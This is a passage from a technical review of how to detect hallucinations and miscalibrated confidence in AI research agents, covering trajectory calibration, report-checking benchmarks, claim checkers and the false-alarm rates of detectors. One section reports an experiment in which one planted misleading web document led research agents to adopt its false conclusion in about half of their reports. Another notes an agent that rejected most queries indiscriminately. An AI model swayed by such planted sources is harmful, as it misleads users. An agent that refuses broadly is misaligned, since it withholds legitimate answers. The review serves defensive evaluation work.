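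HTC improved calibration more than ranking. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, its calibration error was 0.031, compared with 0.686 for the last step's token probabilities, but its AUROC was only 0.644, compared with 0.604. Zhang and colleagues applied temperature scaling, the standard correction, to the simpler scores, but this still left an error of 0.436. In its usual form, temperature scaling only moves a probability towards or away from 50%, so it can't turn an overconfident 90% into a realistic 10%. HTC's regression can make that correction because of its constant b. A fairer comparison would fit the same kind of regression to the last step's score alone.

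Length also accounts for much of the predictive performance. On 3,446 runs pooled from the seven question benchmarks, the five features for the number and length of steps reached an AUROC of 0.783 by themselves, compared with 0.843 for all 48 features. Pooling raises both figures because some benchmarks are much harder than others, so a feature can score well by indicating which benchmark a run came from. HTC never exceeded 0.816 on any single benchmark.

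Calibration also transferred unevenly. After training on simple factual questions, HTC did as well on HotpotQA as a version trained on HotpotQA itself. But after training on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, its calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam was 0.504 instead of 0.031. Its AUROC stayed the same, so the features still ranked the runs equally well, but the constant was wrong for a much harder test.

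Training on all seven question benchmarks together gave the lowest calibration error on GAIA, 0.118. But its Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, was 0.245, only slightly better than the 0.250 from forecasting 50% for every run. The version trained on GAIA had a slightly better Brier score, 0.233, and ranked runs better, with an AUROC of 0.686 compared with 0.647.

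A developer should therefore collect labelled runs of the kind of task the agent will perform. A small number may be enough to correct the average level of confidence. In Lin and colleagues' HotpotQA test, recalibrating with 25 labelled runs improved the forecasts' calibration in about three quarters of trials, but even 200 did not improve how well the forecasts ranked the runs.

HTC's published results cover only finished runs, and many of its features depend on the last step or the total number of steps. A version for use during a task would have to calculate these features from the steps taken so far. Its calibration would need testing at each step, since a low average error could hide overconfidence late in a run, as seen in Lin and colleagues' experiments.

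## Research reports: finding errors in the text and in the research behind it

Research agents combine the difficulties of long text with those of long trajectories. Given a question, an agent plans what to find out, searches the web, reads some pages, summarizes them in notes, and writes a report with citations. The report may contain hundreds of claims, and no database shows at the end whether they are right.

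An agent can make errors at every stage of producing a research report. It may leave one of the user's conditions out of its plan, or a search may return an outdated page. It may then misread a figure or overlook the best evidence. It may omit an important qualification from its notes, and it may cite the wrong source for a claim in the final text.

### How one misreading fills a report

Suppose a town asks an agent whether electric buses would cost less than diesel ones. Early on, the agent opens a study in which bus batteries lost 8% of their capacity over five years, but records the loss as 8% a year. It then finds a manufacturer's page that recommends replacing a battery when it falls to 70% of its capacity and gives a price of $100,000. At 8% a year, a battery would fall below 70% in its fifth year. The agent concludes in its report that a bus needs two new batteries in its 12-year life,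 adding $200,000 to its cost, and that diesel is cheaper.

The manufacturer's page supports the price and the 70% threshold. The conclusions are wrong, but they follow from the notes and agree with one another. Only the sentence about yearly loss conflicts with its source, and a reader has to open the study to notice the conflict. Sampling the final report ten times would probably not reveal the error, because every sample starts from the same notes. A consistency score could reveal it only if the agent read the study again.

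The conclusions may also have no citation of their own. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for expert reports, traces such claims back to citations in earlier sentences or sections. Here that would lead a checker to the study and the manufacturer's page, but the checker would still have to redo the calculation.

Sometimes the source page itself is wrong. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) added one document arguing for a false conclusion to the pages that research agents could retrieve. The share of reports adopting that conclusion rose from 0% to an average of 54.7%. The document's rank in the search results made little difference.

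Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five language models with web search had all recognized as misleading. Three of those models also powered agents in the experiment, so the same model could reject a document when asked about it directly and still adopt its conclusion during research. Telling the agents to verify their evidence reduced the problem, as did having a second agent check the finished report claim by claim, but combining the two did not eliminate it.

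### Checking the plans and notes as well as the report

Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, introduced DeepHalluBench, a benchmark that covers the whole research process. It has four classes of error:

- Grounding errors are claims that the retrieved pages do not support (fabrication), or that the cited page does not support (misattribution).
- Noise-induced errors occur when the agent retrieves relevant evidence but does not use it.
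- Intent errors are plans that ignore one of the user's conditions or depart from the question.
- Propagation errors are later actions that rely on an earlier hallucination.

The misread battery study would be a grounding error, and the search for replacement costs a propagation error.

Commercial agents rarely provide structured logs, so Zhan and colleagues reconstruct each run from what the service's web page displays. A language model splits the run into single claims and actions. An entailment model compares each claim in the report with passages from its cited pages, and passes uncertain cases to a language model. If the cited pages don't support a claim, the checker searches everything the agent retrieved to distinguish misattribution from fabrication. It checks claims in the notes against all the retrieved pages from the start, and also accepts reasonable inferences from earlier supported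 claims.

The claim checker was right on 95.2% of claims in FEVER, which tests claims against Wikipedia, and 87.3% in SciFact-Open, which uses scientific abstracts. Two annotators also reviewed 20 full runs, and the researchers revised their prompts until only about 4% of the units had discrepancies. The rate would probably be higher on new runs, because the researchers apparently used the same runs to guide the revisions.

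Zhan and colleagues chose 75 of the benchmark's 100 queries because two open-source agents hallucinated most on them. They altered the other 25 so that no answer exists. The error rates below are therefore higher than they would be for ordinary questions.

| Agent | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Unused evidence (0 to 1) | Ignored conditions | Actions relying on a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
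| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.28 | 18.8% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 0.31 | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 0.39 | 18.4% | 0.2% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 0.24 | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | 0.48 | – | – |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 0.10 | 28.5% | 0.9% |

Gemini, OpenAI, Perplexity and Qwen have similar total shares of grounding errors (22% to 23%), but different proportions of fabrication and misattribution. A checker that reads only the cited pages can't tell the two apart. Grok's last two columns are empty because its web page doesn't show its plans.

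To study how errors spread, Zhan and colleagues linked each hallucination to earlier ones that entailed it or that it relied on. They did this for the Gemini, OpenAI and Salesforce agents, the only ones that showed enough of their work. For Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that led to others came in the first third of the run. For Salesforce, more than 40% of errors came in the last third.

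The 57% is weak evidence that early errors are especially harmful, because chance alone could produce nearly as much. If errors occurred evenly throughout a run and the links joined random pairs, the earlier error in a pair would fall in the first third of the run 5/9 of the time, or about 56%. An entailment link may also mean only that the agent repeated a claim, and less than 2% of all actions relied on a hallucination. DeepHalluBench therefore shows that unsupported claims appear throughout the research, but not that most of them result from a few early mistakes.

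Zhan and colleagues also report that agents neglect evidence that appears on few pages, but their way of counting could produce this result even if agents had no preference for repeated information. Among the most relevant groups of similar passages, agents ignored 83.6% of the small groups and 74.4% of the large ones. A group counts as used if the agent used any passage in it, so a large group is more likely to count as used. An agent that used each passage independently with a probability of 10% would ignore 90% of single passages and 73% of groups of three.

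The unanswerable queries test whether an agent's refusals are informative. Salesforce's agent correctly rejected 80% of them, but it also rejected about 80% of all the queries with short answers and got none of the answerable ones right. Gemini rejected none of the unanswerable queries. OpenAI's agent got 28% of the answerable queries and 28% of the unanswerable ones right.

### Language models as detectors of errors in text and trajectories

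In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the same method to test how well 14 language models detect errors in text and in agent runs. They had language models plant errors in Wikipedia passages, answers to factual questions and real agent trajectories. Half of the test items contained an error. The detectors could answer "uncertain" for half a point.

| Detector | Text, English | Trajectories, English | Text, Chinese | Trajectories, Chinese | First wrong turn found, English |
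|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 72% | 84% | 65% | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71% | 72% | 63% | 50% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72% | 66% | 69% | 50% | 72% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54% | 67% | 53% | 55% | 65% |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that trajectories are harder than text. The best scores were lower on trajectories. In Chinese, 13 of the 14 models also did worse on trajectories, and the averages were 64% for text and 51% for trajectories. In English, however, at least eight models did better on trajectories, and the averages were about 66% for text and 68% for trajectories.

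The two tests require different abilities. In the text test, the detector has no source and must rely on its own knowledge of the facts, which favors large models. In a trajectory, an error conflicts with something in the record, such as a tool's output, so even a small model with little factual knowledge can find it. Checking a research report requires both abilities, because the agent may misstate a page it read or repeat an error from that page.

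The last column shows how often the detector found the first wrong turn in trajectories that contained an error. Errors that agents make on their own seem much harder to trace. In *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), people marked the earliest step whose correction would have led to the right answer. The best of 13 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found this step in 41.1% of runs. GPT-5's accuracy was 40.3% for runs of up to five steps and 23.9% for runs of 11 or more.

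Planted errors are not the only reason for the gap between the two benchmarks. Liu and colleagues removed runs on which four language models agreed, which left the hard cases, and they tested older models. Their annotators also agreed on the step only 77.9% of the time at first. Still, there is some evidence that planted errors differ from natural ones. When Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on their own data, the models got better at finding planted errors but worse on the runs from AgentHallu. But across the 14 models that were not fine-tuned, results on planted and natural errors were strongly correlated. Planted errors may therefore be good enough for choosing a detector but not for training one.

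These detectors read the finished output. OpenHalDet, the benchmark by Li and colleagues, mostly compares uncertainty scores and probes instead, so it can show whether a method that works well on questions also works well on other kinds of output. The table gives AUROC for five of its detectors on outputs from Llama-3.1-8B. The last row uses the averages for all the detectors to compare their ranking on each kind of output with their ranking on questions.

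| Detector | Questions | Answers from retrieved text | Summaries | Code | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA (a probe) | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Stated confidence | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| EigenScore | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Rank correlation with questions | – | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.85 |

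How detectors rank on questions is a good guide to how they rank on summaries, tool calls and answers from retrieved text, but hardly any guide to how they rank on code. Even where the ranking is similar, the scores may differ. The best detector, for example, scored 0.82 on questions but only 0.68 on summaries.

This result is less encouraging for research agents because the benchmark's tool calls are single outputs, not long trajectories. Li and colleagues also split every dataset into training and test parts, so SAPLMA was trained on some labelled tool calls and tested on others. The result suggests which method to train, but a probe trained on questions might still fail on tool calls.

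### Support by a source and truth

Benchmarks for reports often measure whether the sources support the claims. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025), for example, calculates "factuality" from how well each cited source supports its claim. This test passes false claims copied from unreliable pages and fails true claims that have no source. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, finds no benchmark that checks the full chain from a claim to its citation, the passage cited, and the reliability of the source.

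Retrieval also affects uncertainty scores. If a page in the model's context gives a birth year, the model will copy it with high probability, whether or not the year is right. The score then measures the model's confidence in what the page contains. A stated confidence can have the same problem if the model bases it only on the page.

Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, propose a method called FRANQ that estimates support and truth separately. If F is the probability that the retrieved text supports a claim, then

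P(true) = F × P(true | supported) + (1 − F) × P(true | not supported)

F comes from AlignScore, the model that Mujahid and colleagues tested on summaries. For long answers, the second factor is based on the probability of the claim's tokens with the retrieved text in the context, and the last factor on their probability without it, which reflects what the model learned in training. Fadeeva and colleagues use labelled claims to convert both scores into probabilities that the claim is true, with one conversion for supported claims and another for the rest.

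Suppose F is 0.2 for a claim that the model knows from training, and the two factors are 0.95 and 0.60. FRANQ then gives the claim a score of 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.67. A support check alone would give it 0.2 and flag it.

The tests used 76 questions with long answers and four datasets with short ones. The table shows PRR, calculated with at most half of the outputs rejected. The middle score is claim-conditioned probability for long answers and semantic entropy for short ones.

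| Model | Long: support only | Long: middle score | Long: FRANQ | Short: support only | Short: middle score | Short: FRANQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Llama 8B | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Falcon 3B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Gemma (4B long, 12B short) | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

FRANQ helps most on long answers, but all its scores there are lower than on short ones. On short answers, it beat the best competing method by less than 0.02 on three models and lost to a trained classifier on Gemma. Fadeeva and colleagues report that in every long-answer test, the best method was one of the three versions of FRANQ they tried. However, the version that uses the same labelled claims for both conversions scored 0.40 on Gemma and −0.05 on Llama 8B, so a user who had to choose a version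 in advance could get poor results.

In another test on short answers, GPT-4o rewrote half of the retrieved passages to contain plausible false facts. The PRR of the support check fell to −0.03, while semantic entropy reached 0.45 and FRANQ 0.48. This is direct evidence that support is a poor guide to truth when sources are unreliable. But Fadeeva and colleagues changed FRANQ for this test so that it used the probability without retrieved text for supported claims too. Users who don't know that their sources are wrong would have no reason to make that change.

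Comparing a page with the model's memory also works only for facts the model has learned. People use research agents largely to find recent or obscure facts, which the model may never have learned. When it hasn't, only a second, independent source can show that the page is wrong.

### Why most flags may be false alarms

A report with few errors creates another difficulty. Suppose a detector catches 90% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. In a report with 300 claims, 6 of them false, it flags 0.90 × 6 = 5.4 false claims and 0.05 × 294 = 14.7 true ones. That makes about 20 flags, of which about 5 are right. In general, if a share π of claims is false, the detector catches a share r of them, and it wrongly flags a share f of true claims, then

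share of flags that are right = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

If half of the claims were false, as in the tests by Qiu and colleagues, 95% of the same detector's flags would be right. Its AUROC would be the same in both cases, because AUROC doesn't depend on how common errors are.

Current detectors are weaker than this one. The probes that Obeso and colleagues trained on long answers caught about 70% of hallucinated details but also flagged 10% of supported ones. In the report with six false claims, they would flag about 34 claims, 4 of which are false.

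Such a detector can still save work, because someone who checks the 20 flagged claims instead of all 300 finds five of the six errors on average. But a program that deletes every flagged claim would remove about 15 true claims along with the five errors. The detector could wrongly flag no more than 1.8% of true claims if half of its flags are to be right.

The six errors may also share one cause, as in the bus report. A detector that scored six unrelated errors independently would almost never miss all of them. But if it assigns the same confidence to every conclusion that follows from one misreading, it may catch all of them or none.

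It is unclear how many claims in real reports are false. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) found that 27.0% of the claims it sampled from 15 reports were unsupported, excluding planted errors. It deliberately sampled important and risky claims, so the share in a whole report is probably lower. If that share were also 27%, the detector with a 90% catch rate would be correct in 87% of its flags.

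### Confidence scores and claim checkers for reports

*Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (Yuan, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an agent that attaches a confidence score to claims in its reports. Because open-ended reports have no reference answers, the researchers tested calibration on xBench-DeepSearch, a set of search questions. The agent's normalized calibration error was 0.34, slightly lower than Claude 4 Sonnet's 0.36 but still large. For reports, they observe only that confidence was higher for scientific facts and numbers than for philosophical or political topics, which doesn't show that the scores separate true claims from false ones.

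The score is meant to reflect how well the evidence supports a conclusion, so bad sources also make it unreliable. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, confidence rose from 3 to 8 when the agent opened a page whose text was identical to the search result it had already seen. *DualStake* (2026) asks an agent for its confidence after each search and again after the final answer. The agent sees no new evidence between the last search and the answer, so comparing those two values shows whether writing the answer changes its confidence.

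Checking claims against new evidence has worked better. Huang and colleagues tested checkers on 621 claims from reports in five fields. Four older methods, which break up claims or match them with short search results, judged only 52.5% to 58.5% of the claims correctly, while calling every claim supported would have been correct for about 59%. Bakman and colleagues used one of the four, SAFE, to label claims in long answers, so a labeling method that works for biographies may be almost worthless for research reports.

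The paper's own checker, DeepFact-Eval, reads the whole report for context, searches for several documents, and generates follow-up questions about details in each. It was right on 83.4% of the claims with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5. These figures may be somewhat too high because experts had revised the labels after reading DeepFact-Eval's arguments. But it also reached 84.6% accuracy on SciFact, a separate set of scientific claims.

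DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 costs $1.16 per claim, or about $350 for a report with 300 claims. Checking related claims in groups of ten reduces the cost to $0.21 per claim but lowers accuracy to 76.3%. The published results imply that the full version catches about 79% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 12% of supported ones. If six of the 300 claims in a report were false, about one in eight flags would be correct.

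Human experts also need help finding errors. Huang and colleagues hid 143 claims with known labels among the claims that specialists checked in their own fields. Of the 143, 120 contained planted errors. The specialists labelled 60.8% correctly, which means they recognized between 53% and 73% of the planted errors. They then reviewed verdicts and evidence from three successively stronger checkers, and their accuracy rose to 90.9%, though part of the gain may come from seeing the same claims again. The specialists still used their own judgment. In 13.3% of the cases, they kept a correct label although the checker was wrong, and a wrong checker misled them in only 2.8%.
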